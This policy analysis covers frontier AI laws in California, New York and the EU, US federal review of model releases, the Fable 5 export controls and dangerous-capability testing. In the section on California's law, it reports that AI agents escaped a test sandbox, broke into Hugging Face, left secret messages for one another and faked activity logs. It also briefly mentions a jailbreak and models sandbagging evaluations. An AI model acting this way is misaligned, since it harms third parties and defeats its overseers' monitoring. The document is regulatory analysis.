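Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final, amended version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, but it does not take effect until 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment brought the act much closer to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that legislators adopted California's $500 million revenue test and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

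The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats SB 53's definitions of a frontier model, catastrophic risk and critical safety incident almost word for word, and requires the same kind of framework and transparency report. New York requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, whereas California requires it to describe how it "approaches" them. New York's wording could make a vague framework easier to challenge, though no court has ruled on this.

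Developers must report critical safety incidents sooner, within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe so. A developer therefore can't delay the deadline by putting off a formal conclusion. It also needs the state's agreement to report on internal use less often than every three months.

New York also requires registration. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of the cost of running the scheme. The statement covers the company's identity, offices, major owners and contacts, and the developer must renew it at least every two years. Registration isn't a safety licence, because the statute doesn't make the filing depend on any test result.

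A new office in the Department of Financial Services will run the system and can write rules. That power may matter more than any of the differences in wording, since the office could add detail without another act.

### The EU's AI Act and its Code of Practice

The European threshold is ten times lower. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 operations, regardless of the developer's revenue. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for AI company staff, explains that the developer of such a model must meet the Act's safety requirements if it deploys the model in the EU, unless the European AI Office grants a waiver.

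Developers must notify the European Commission when they know they are developing one of these models. The Commission should therefore learn of a particular model before its release, which neither state law guarantees. The Act also requires the developer to evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (red-teaming), assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

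The Act leaves most of the method to the voluntary Code of Practice, whose Safety and Security chapter covers four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk does not include manipulation.

The Code deals with a common weakness of safety testing, which is that evaluators may have too little time or access to find a danger. Where the risk assessment calls for it, evaluators should get enough computing power, staff and documentation, and possibly a version of the model with minimal safeguards. Kodama and Chen report that the Code recommends at least 20 business days of access before release. That is a long time given how quickly developers now release models.

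Signatories must also have qualified independent evaluators test each new frontier model, unless the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been assessed, or they searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. In the second case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when they judge the risk. The first exception is likely to matter more, because many releases are modest variations on an earlier model. Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 5 relied on the same reasoning.

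The developer submits its evidence to the AI Office in a Model Report. The report resembles a safety case because it explains how the developer tested the model, what safeguards it applied and why it considers the remaining risks acceptable. It is due by the time the model goes on the market. If a developer is acting in good faith and submits an interim report, the AI Office can allow it up to 15 more business days, so the full report may arrive after the model's release.

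Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the Code's signatories, and xAI has signed the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign. ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching* quotes Meta's chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, as saying that the Code's measures "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". Companies that do not sign must still obey the Act. They must show by other adequate means that they comply, and they can expect more requests for information and access.

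These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate, order corrections or impose fines until 2 August 2026 (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026). It can now demand documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation and require a developer to reduce a risk. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those in regulated products, until December 2027 or later, but enforcement for general-purpose models began on time (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*).

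### One invented model under all three laws

Suppose a company trains a model called Heron with 3 × 10^26 operations and launches it in California, New York and the EU on 1 March 2027. The company had revenue of $2 billion in 2026 and has signed the Code of Practice.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why the law applies | Over 10^26 operations; revenue over $500 million | Same tests | Over 10^25 operations |
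| Before launch | Publish a framework; send summaries on internal use | Same, plus file a disclosure statement | Notify the Commission; evaluate Heron, normally with outside evaluators as well |
| By launch day | Publish a transparency report | Same | Give the AI Office a Model Report |
| Tests the company must run | Those its framework promises | Same | Model evaluation and adversarial testing |
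| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is at risk | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | About $60 million |

If the company had used only 5 × 10^25 operations, Heron would fall outside both state laws but still be covered by the European one. If the company had used the original amount but earned $400 million, it would not need a framework in California or New York, but it would still have to publish basic information and report critical incidents.

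Only the EU directly requires testing. In the two states, the duty to test comes from the company's own framework. If a company commits in its framework to a biology evaluation before each release, skipping that evaluation is a violation. The law requires the company to disclose a summary of its assessments but does not prescribe what a good assessment contains.

Even the EU sets no score that Heron would have to reach. The company defines its own risk tiers and decides which are acceptable. The AI Office can challenge whether those choices are adequate, while California's attorney general mainly has to show that the company broke its own commitments or made a misleading statement. A $1 million penalty would be only 0.05% of Heron's annual revenue, so the publicity from a lawsuit would probably do more harm.

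China has a numerical pass mark. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, apply based on the kind of service, regardless of the model's size. A company whose public service could influence opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities. In practice, the regulator must accept the filing before the public launch. A technical document of February 2024 listed 31 risks, including prohibited political content, discrimination and infringement of other people's rights, and required acceptable answers to at least 90% of sampled test questions. These tests can keep a product off the market, but they mostly cover what a chatbot tells its users and would reveal little about whether an agent could break into a network. The measures also don't apply to a model that a company uses only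 for its own research.

### The first test of California's law

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal test of hacking ability had escaped their sandbox and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools. SB 53 had been in force for more than six months, but on 10 August an official from the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local.

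The statute defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Two of them, theft of or tampering with a model's weights and loss of control over a model, count only if someone dies or is injured. A third requires actual harm from a catastrophic risk, which for property damage means a loss of more than $1 billion. The break-in met none of these conditions.

The remaining kind does not require an injury. It covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. The law excludes evaluations designed to elicit this deception. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack.

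The distinction matters because METR later found that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, published their findings in late August, after the official gave the state's view. Faking logs is arguably deception aimed at monitoring. It is harder to say whether the faked logs demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and a regulator could decide either way.

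Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the hack, the most prominent enforcement step in California so far. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law was never meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident. That is a fair description of the statute, and it is why the public depended on OpenAI and Hugging Face to disclose what had happened.

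OpenAI has asked for a wider law, although it opposed SB 53 and its leaders opposed SB 1047. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. The proposed definition would cover the Hugging Face break-in, but it might not cover an agent that damaged another company's systems without exposing confidential information.

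The European rules have less of a track record. During the first year of duties, until August 2026, the AI Office could only gather information and hold technical compliance dialogues with developers, and could not issue fines. The Code defines incidents more broadly than California does. Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days and serious harm to property within 15 days, even if the damage is below a billion dollars. They must also analyse the root cause and send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

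### What California still lacks

In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to put laws like SB 53 into practice. Under SB 53's approach, companies design their own safety practices because they have most of the expertise, and government checks their claims. *Trust but Verify* supports this approach and calls SB 53 a critical first step. But it finds that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models, ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and respond to the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research.

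Some of the people involved have since joined the organisations concerned: one member of the writing group now works at the Office of Emergency Services, another at Anthropic, and an adviser at OpenAI. Their experience is useful, but these jobs are relevant when they recommend an approach that leaves much of the design to companies.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a campaign group, had identified the same weakness a year earlier. Its *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objected that the law holds companies to their commitments without any systematic way to check compliance. The state has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions. This is a strong objection, because if a developer skips a test promised in its safety framework and nothing goes wrong, only its staff may ever know.

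In September 2026 California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations that verify AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors and standards for their independence. According to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), California is the third state with a law on independent verification, after Connecticut and Virginia.

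Under recommendations California published on 18 November, developers could no longer comply with the law simply by keeping their own promises. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists minimum standards set by the state, mandatory independent testing throughout training and deployment, and power to order an emergency shutdown. The recommendations would also let the state cap the use of AI systems that design their own successors. Most of these proposals would need legislation.

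Legislators may also have to change the computing threshold. Carnegie considers it an open question which companies the law should cover, and SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to recommend any changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. A threshold of 10^26 operations is easy to apply before training starts, but it measures how much computing the training uses rather than how dangerous the model is. The Legislature acknowledged in the act that models from smaller companies might one day pose catastrophic risks too.

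### Do the laws overlap too much?

Developers say they would rather follow one set of rules. Shen and Lim's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* reports that Anthropic supported SB 53 early on but would prefer a consistent federal approach. President Trump went further in a December 2025 executive order, calling for a "minimally burdensome" national standard in place of "50 discordant State ones", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The practical concern is that an incident can set off several deadlines at once, and the engineers who must stop the damage may be the only people who can explain it to regulators.

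State legislators reply that Congress has not passed a national rule, and that they wrote both laws to accommodate one. California and New York can each accept a federal incident-reporting standard in place of their own if it is at least as strict, although New York would still require a copy of each report. California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and it bars the state's cities and counties from adding their own rules on how developers manage catastrophic risk.

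Some members of Congress also oppose leaving regulation to the states. Ro Khanna, one of the California representatives who urged Newsom to veto SB 1047, told Mission Local after the OpenAI hack that he had no regrets because he believes regulation belongs at the federal level. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both California bills, thinks SB 1047 would have covered the incident. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's original bill, called the veto a mistake. He argued that governments should plan their response before an attack, as they do in national security.

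So far, the complaint that state laws are inconsistent is weak for frontier models. New York copied California's definitions, and a company can satisfy both states' incident-reporting rules by meeting the 72-hour deadline. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists Illinois as a third state with a frontier law, also built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The EU requires much more, but Anthropic has used one round of tests for both California and the EU, so much of the duplication is in the paperwork. The complaint will become stronger if New York's new office writes its own detailed rules and California adopts compulsory standards that differ from them.

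## Can a government hold up a release?

The United States has no federal equivalent of California's SB 53 or the EU's AI Act, so federal officials have mostly tested frontier models by agreement with their developers. But in June 2026 they forced Anthropic to withdraw two models it had released and asked OpenAI to limit the launch of one of its own, although an executive order signed that month had disclaimed mandatory licensing.

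### Testing by agreement

The main civilian tester is CAISI, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. NIST already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models.

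Under these agreements, government evaluators can test a model before and after its release. Developers often supply a version with reduced or no safeguards, for the same reason they use helpful-only versions in their own tests. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, and experts from across government can take part. This may be the government's main advantage over a private evaluator, because officials can draw on secret knowledge of how foreign hackers work.

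CAISI has little leverage over what developers do after testing. NIST describes the aim as "voluntary product improvements", so a developer that disagrees with a finding can release its model anyway. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, notes that the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public reporting on the tests and left out other frontier companies. The centre is also small, with a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of that of its British counterpart, UK AISI, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report.

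### What Executive Order 14409 asks for

President Trump had dropped an earlier order on frontier models. Its opponents feared that "voluntary" review would become licensing and slow American companies down, though Lawfare considered the order a very mild response to the risk. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Section 3 gave federal agencies 60 days to set up a review of new models.

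The agencies first had to develop a classified benchmark of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's secret networks, decides which models cross the threshold and become "covered frontier models".

This definition has an advantage over the computing thresholds in state law because it depends on what a model can do. But a developer can't calculate in advance whether a model will be covered. The definition also considers only the danger of cyberattacks, so a model that was excellent at virology but mediocre at hacking would fall outside the scheme.

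The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with three parts. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government then choose those partners together to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure such as power and water systems.

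In the order's text, the 30 days come before release to the partners, though news reports often describe them as a wait before public release. The order sets no limit on how long the partners can have the model to themselves, so the public could wait much longer than 30 days. The order also doesn't explain what the government should do with its early access. Press accounts cited by Just Security suggest that officials would use the time to find and fix weaknesses before attackers could exploit them.

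The section ends with a disclaimer that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The Congressional Research Service sees possible gaps in a voluntary scheme: a major developer might decline to take part, the definition might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the danger.

### How Commerce took Fable 5 offline

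On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before giving access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign national anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Commerce based the letter on export control law, not the new executive order. Under that law, it can send a company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that certain exports now require a licence. The notice takes effect immediately and without public consultation. Commerce has often sent such letters to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, as Just Security explains.

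According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Commerce cited two provisions. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that permits interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation against exports that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown calls it unprecedented to apply these provisions to all foreigners, whatever their country or purpose.

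A more basic problem is that Fable's users never receive the model. They send questions and get answers, while the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department advised companies that remote use of cloud software was not an export as long as no technology or source code was transferred.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers that Commerce might reply that giving a foreign laboratory access to a model amounts to handing over the technology. The laboratory can ask the model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. But the export rules let a company give a foreigner in the United States the machine-readable version of a program, even though a skilled engineer could work backwards from it to the source code. If that isn't an export, it is hard to see why giving access to a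 model should be one merely because distillation is possible.

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) is more sympathetic to the government and finds its authority at least plausible on its face. The rules cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, and a model's instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. That argument supports controlling dangerous answers, but to justify cutting off all foreign users, Commerce would also have to show that Anthropic's filters could not stop such answers.

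The two sides disagreed about how serious the flaw was. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had found a jailbreak that could produce a working cyber weapon. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a much smaller problem. It says the technique was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix its bugs, and that this exposed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find.

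Both accounts are hard to check, because the government published no evidence and Anthropic was defending its main product. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce undersecretary in charge of export controls, later denied that a call from Amazon's chief executive had prompted the letter.

 

S&P Global reports that he told lawmakers the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and named CAISI as the part of Commerce that does such assessments. Anthropic says government testers had also helped attack Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. Testing before release evidently did not settle whether the model was safe enough to sell, even though the government took part.

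On 26 June, Commerce exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and a set of trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says access returned the next day, 19 days after the letter. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick attached conditions, which Anthropic accepted.

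One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, had sued on 23 June to overturn the directive. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which made a ruling on remote access much less urgent.

### OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6

While Fable 5 was still offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to restrict its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to limit a model before launch.

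OpenAI agreed and on 26 June began a limited preview that lasted about two weeks. Quartz (2026) reports that the company planned to start with 20 partners and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees the government was approving access "customer by customer".

OpenAI presented the arrangement as a temporary step toward a repeatable process. It also said publicly that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including network defenders. This is a serious drawback, since a hospital that isn't on the approved list has to wait for a tool that could find security flaws in its systems, while attackers may already have something nearly as good.

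### The framework that nobody outside can read

The agencies finished the voluntary framework on time. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that it was final but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that litigates against what it considers abuses of executive power, requested the text of the White House AI framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued four federal bodies on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) sets out the group's complaint that the executive branch is choosing which companies can release products, and which customers can have them, without oversight from Congress or the public. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that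 more than two dozen organisations from the left and right also asked the White House to publish the framework.

On 30 October the government withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. It had to describe each one in an index for the court case, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises. One is the framework itself, which is seven pages long and dated 31 July. Another 28 are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access to a covered model, dated from 25 June, the day before OpenAI's preview began, to 17 September. The last is a draft of an executive order from May, which the government cites as its only document on the legal authority for the scheme.

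The government argues that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security" and that the partners' names come from confidential customer lists. There is a good case for keeping the benchmark secret, since publishing it would show attackers which abilities worry the NSA and let developers train their models to score below the threshold. But these risks don't explain why the public can't know how long a review may last or whether a developer can appeal.

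De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, cites export rules as a precedent. For decades, the government has published thresholds for encryption and computer hardware but kept its assessment methods classified, so companies could work out their obligations without learning the secrets. For AI, she suggests a public list of the kinds of capability that trigger a review, a maximum review period, and annual figures on the number of models reviewed and the results. She also reports that roughly 100 organisations had early access by August, under unpublished criteria.

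### Who tests first, and whom the testers answer to

In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had reviewed them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The stated reason was that "they're American companies". By 11 October the administration had withdrawn the request, according to a newspaper report cited in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026).

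The request would have weakened testing with little benefit to American security. UK AISI is much better funded than CAISI and had helped test Fable 5. Making it wait its turn would either cut its testing time before release or delay the release. The episode also showed how much Britain's access depends on another government's goodwill. Two days after the reported reversal, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unknown whether the secret framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

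CAISI's director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and his replacement resigned after a few months. Soon after Trump signed the June order, the administration reportedly told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models, and in August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. In the autumn the centre became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its acting director also runs NIST.

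In November the Associated Press, citing two unnamed former officials, reported that the White House had asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that political appointees could soften or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Others think that closeness to the president could bring the centre more attention and money, both of which it could use, with a budget of $10 million. Without the published reports, outsiders can no longer compare what the testers found with what the White House did, which makes the critics' worry harder to dismiss.

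### A voluntary scheme or a licence in all but name?

Defenders of the voluntary reading can point out that the order expressly disclaims licensing and creates no penalty for a developer that stays out. Developers also have their own reasons to take part, since they get help from agencies that know how real attackers operate, and they can tell customers that the government has examined the model. OpenAI described its limited preview as a voluntary step taken after a process had been announced but before it was complete. On this view, the events of June were an improvised response to a sudden jump in hacking ability, and it would be unfair to judge the finished framework by them.

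The pace of releases since then somewhat supports this reading. Google and Anthropic kept releasing models rapidly through the autumn, and when Anthropic paused at the end of November, it gave its own classifiers as the reason. But because the government doesn't publish its designations, outsiders can't tell which of these models were reviewed or whether any developer had to wait.

The opposing case rests on what happens to a company that refuses a government request. By the government's account, officials asked Anthropic to fix or withdraw Fable 5, Anthropic declined, and Commerce then took away its two best models. Two weeks later, officials asked OpenAI for a restricted launch, and OpenAI agreed but said it disliked the arrangement. Officials didn't need to threaten anyone, since every developer had just seen what could follow a refusal. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model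 disappear* concluded that a company now needs the government's permission to release a frontier model. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the framework "voluntary" in name only.

Officials also control who gets early access. They approved OpenAI's early customers one at a time, and kept sending messages clearing trusted partners for weeks after the framework was complete. A government that can decide which bank or software company gets a powerful tool first can favor its friends. The danger is plausible because the administration was already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models.

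The second reading fits June better. Anthropic's choice was not very voluntary, because the alternative was to lose its main product overnight. Still, "licence" is a slightly too generous word for what Commerce did. A licence applicant normally knows the criteria, gets a decision by a certain date and can appeal, and Anthropic had none of these protections. The government's power was also weaker than a licensing agency's, since it depended on an interpretation of export law that a court might well have rejected.

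The evidence for the period since August is too limited to choose between the two. A refusal would be the most informative event. If a developer publicly declined a review of a covered model, released the model anyway and faced no retaliation, it would be fair to call the scheme voluntary.

### What power would the government need?

An executive order can direct how agencies use their existing powers, but only Congress can create a new licensing system. De Mooy notes that the government might use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence, to make companies hand over models for testing. However, requiring a company to share a model is different from forbidding its release.

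Export law can restrict foreign users, but it gives the government no obvious power to stop an American company from serving Americans. The June letter cut off Americans only because Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were American. A developer that verified nationality could have kept serving them while it disputed the restrictions on foreign users with the Commerce Department. Export law is therefore poorly suited to a danger that could just as easily come from an American criminal.

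Other existing laws have similar limits. Commerce could add AI models to its public list of controlled items, and Mayer Brown suggests that it could publish technical criteria so that every developer would know whether the controls applied to it. That would be fairer than a secret letter, but it would still cover only exports. The president's sanctions powers reach more kinds of transaction, and sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. But the sanctions law protects "informational materials", which may include a model's answers.

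In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the Commerce Department authority over foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. If it became law, the act would strengthen one of the weakest points in the case against Fable, but it would not establish a general power over releases.

To block a domestic release, the government would need a statute specifying which models an agency can examine, how dangerous a model must be before the agency can stop it, and how a developer can challenge the decision. Congress would also have to decide what happens if the agency misses its deadline. De Mooy wants the release to go ahead in that case unless the government invokes a specific legal power and explains why. A new medicine, by contrast, stays off the market until the regulator approves it. The choice matters a great deal for an agency with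 $10 million a year, because an overworked tester will let dangerous models through if a missed deadline allows release, and hold up harmless ones if it doesn't.

Anthropic supports such a power, even though it was the first company hurt by an improvised version of it. Days before the letter arrived, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should be able to block a model when an outside assessment finds unacceptable risks, with protection against political favouritism. Rozenshtein agrees that Congress must set the standards and procedure if the federal government wants to control whether frontier models are available.

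### What Congress has in front of it

Most of the federal proposals would require testing or disclosure without giving the government a general power to block releases. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, a discussion draft, combines transparency rules, independent audits and security testing for models above the same computing threshold as California's. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 would require evaluation before deployment for certain AI systems, but it addresses civil rights rather than cyberattacks or weapons.

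The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, comes closest to a compulsory version of what CAISI does. Developers of the most advanced models would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme and could not deploy their models if they refused. But if a developer cooperated and its model tested badly, the bill would not expressly give the department power to block the release.

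A mandatory test without a veto would close the largest gap in the present system, which is that a developer can decline to be tested. It would also put any warning on record before the release, so a company that ignored the warning would find it hard to plead ignorance later. Withholding the veto could reduce political interference, because officials who can't block a model have less to trade for favours. The weakness is that the pressure on the company depends on other people learning the result. If the findings stayed classified, as the NSA's benchmark does, a developer could release the model anyway with little damage to its reputation.

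Two other bills would apply after something has gone wrong. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders and the relevant committees when it receives a report of a serious incident. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026 (DW, *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models*, 2026), the same week OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. A power to block releases would not have prevented that attack, because it happened during an internal test.

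## How are dangerous capabilities measured, and how far can the results be trusted?

If Congress let an agency block dangerous models, the agency would need evidence that a model was dangerous, as developers already do to apply their own thresholds. Most of this evidence comes from capability evaluations. These almost never involve the feared event itself, because having a model help start an epidemic, for example, would be too dangerous a test. Testers instead choose a safer task that requires some of the same skills and use the result to estimate the real danger.

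A high score is fairly easy to interpret, since the model can do at least that much, but a low score is harder to interpret. The model may lack the ability, or the testers may have chosen the wrong task, given the model too little help or missed signs that it was holding back.

### Five steps from a harm to a decision

Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 for CB-1, its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, illustrate how an evaluation works. Testers begin by describing the attacker, what they would have to do to cause harm, and where they would probably fail without help. For CB-1, the attacker has a basic technical education. Anthropic assumes that making a weapon takes many steps, most of which can go wrong, so it focuses on whether a model could help someone through a long project more than on whether it would answer a single dangerous question.

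The testers then choose tasks to stand in for the harm. Besides two long virology tasks, Anthropic used the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of multiple-choice questions that include images. Human experts averaged 0.22 on it and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58. Specialists also tried to plan an attack with the model's help and rated that help from 0, for nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search, to 4, for the rare insights of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median rating was 2, for saving an expert meaningful time. Two chemists thought the model was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third rated its help 0. With so few raters, one person's experience can change the overall result.

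Some tasks replace the harmful aim with a useful one. In one exercise, five biologists with doctorates each worked with an expert in using AI and had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Two of the biologists were plant disease specialists and three were general microbiologists, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans came from the specialists. This suggests that the model made up for much of the missing expertise in planning, though no team had to make its plan work in a greenhouse.

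To elicit the model's capabilities, Anthropic generally gave participants a helpful-only version with web search, research tools and time to reason. Even that version occasionally refused or did poorly on a small fraction of the biology tasks, though Anthropic doesn't think this changed its conclusions.

The fourth step is to compare the results with the threshold. For its automated tests, Anthropic decides in advance what score it would consider notable, and Mythos 5.1 exceeded that score on both long virology tasks. But a notable score doesn't establish that a model has crossed CB-1, because that threshold depends on what a person could do with the model in the real world. Anthropic says only that the results support the view that Mythos 5.1 may have crossed it.

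Finally, the developer has to allow for whatever the tests missed. Anthropic dropped its fixed safety margin in 2024 and has since provided a margin by being cautious about safeguards. It treats Mythos 5.1 as having CB-1 capabilities, though it isn't sure the model has them. It concluded that the model fell short of CB-2, the threshold for new weapons, but still restricts more biology research with it than with weaker models. This is a sensible way to handle doubt, but nobody outside the company can say how large the margin is.

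A test can reveal little about a dangerous capability if it measures a poor proxy for it. Anthropic plans to retire a test of whether models can design DNA that would get past the screening at gene-synthesis companies. Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for one of ten pathogens, but the automatic grading can pass designs that would not work biologically and reject some that might. Anthropic increasingly doubts that the scores indicate whether a design would work.

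### Did AI help beginners in a real laboratory?

A model that beats virologists at answering questions might still be of little use to a beginner doing laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this with 153 people who had very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models of mid-2025, with safety classifiers switched off, and 76 to use the internet alone.

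Over eight weeks, the participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a working laboratory. They attempted five tasks without human guidance, using a virus that does not cause disease. Together, the tasks resemble the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The people who graded their samples didn't know which group each came from.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%, but the difference was not quite statistically significant by the usual standard. It was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, but that comparison is weaker because the people who dropped out of one group may have differed from those who dropped out of the other.

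The results favoured AI more when partial progress was counted. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Pooling the evidence, they estimated that AI made a beginner about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95% range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have made success somewhat less likely or more than doubled its likelihood.

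The trial was too small to settle the question because the work proved much harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. At the low completion rates that occurred, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion. The lack of a significant difference therefore doesn't show that AI made no difference.

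Many participants also got less out of the models than an expert would have. They received four hours of training in using AI before the trial, but 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. For the cloning task, the models often gave people incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Practice might have helped somewhat, although people who used AI more did not do noticeably better at growing cells.

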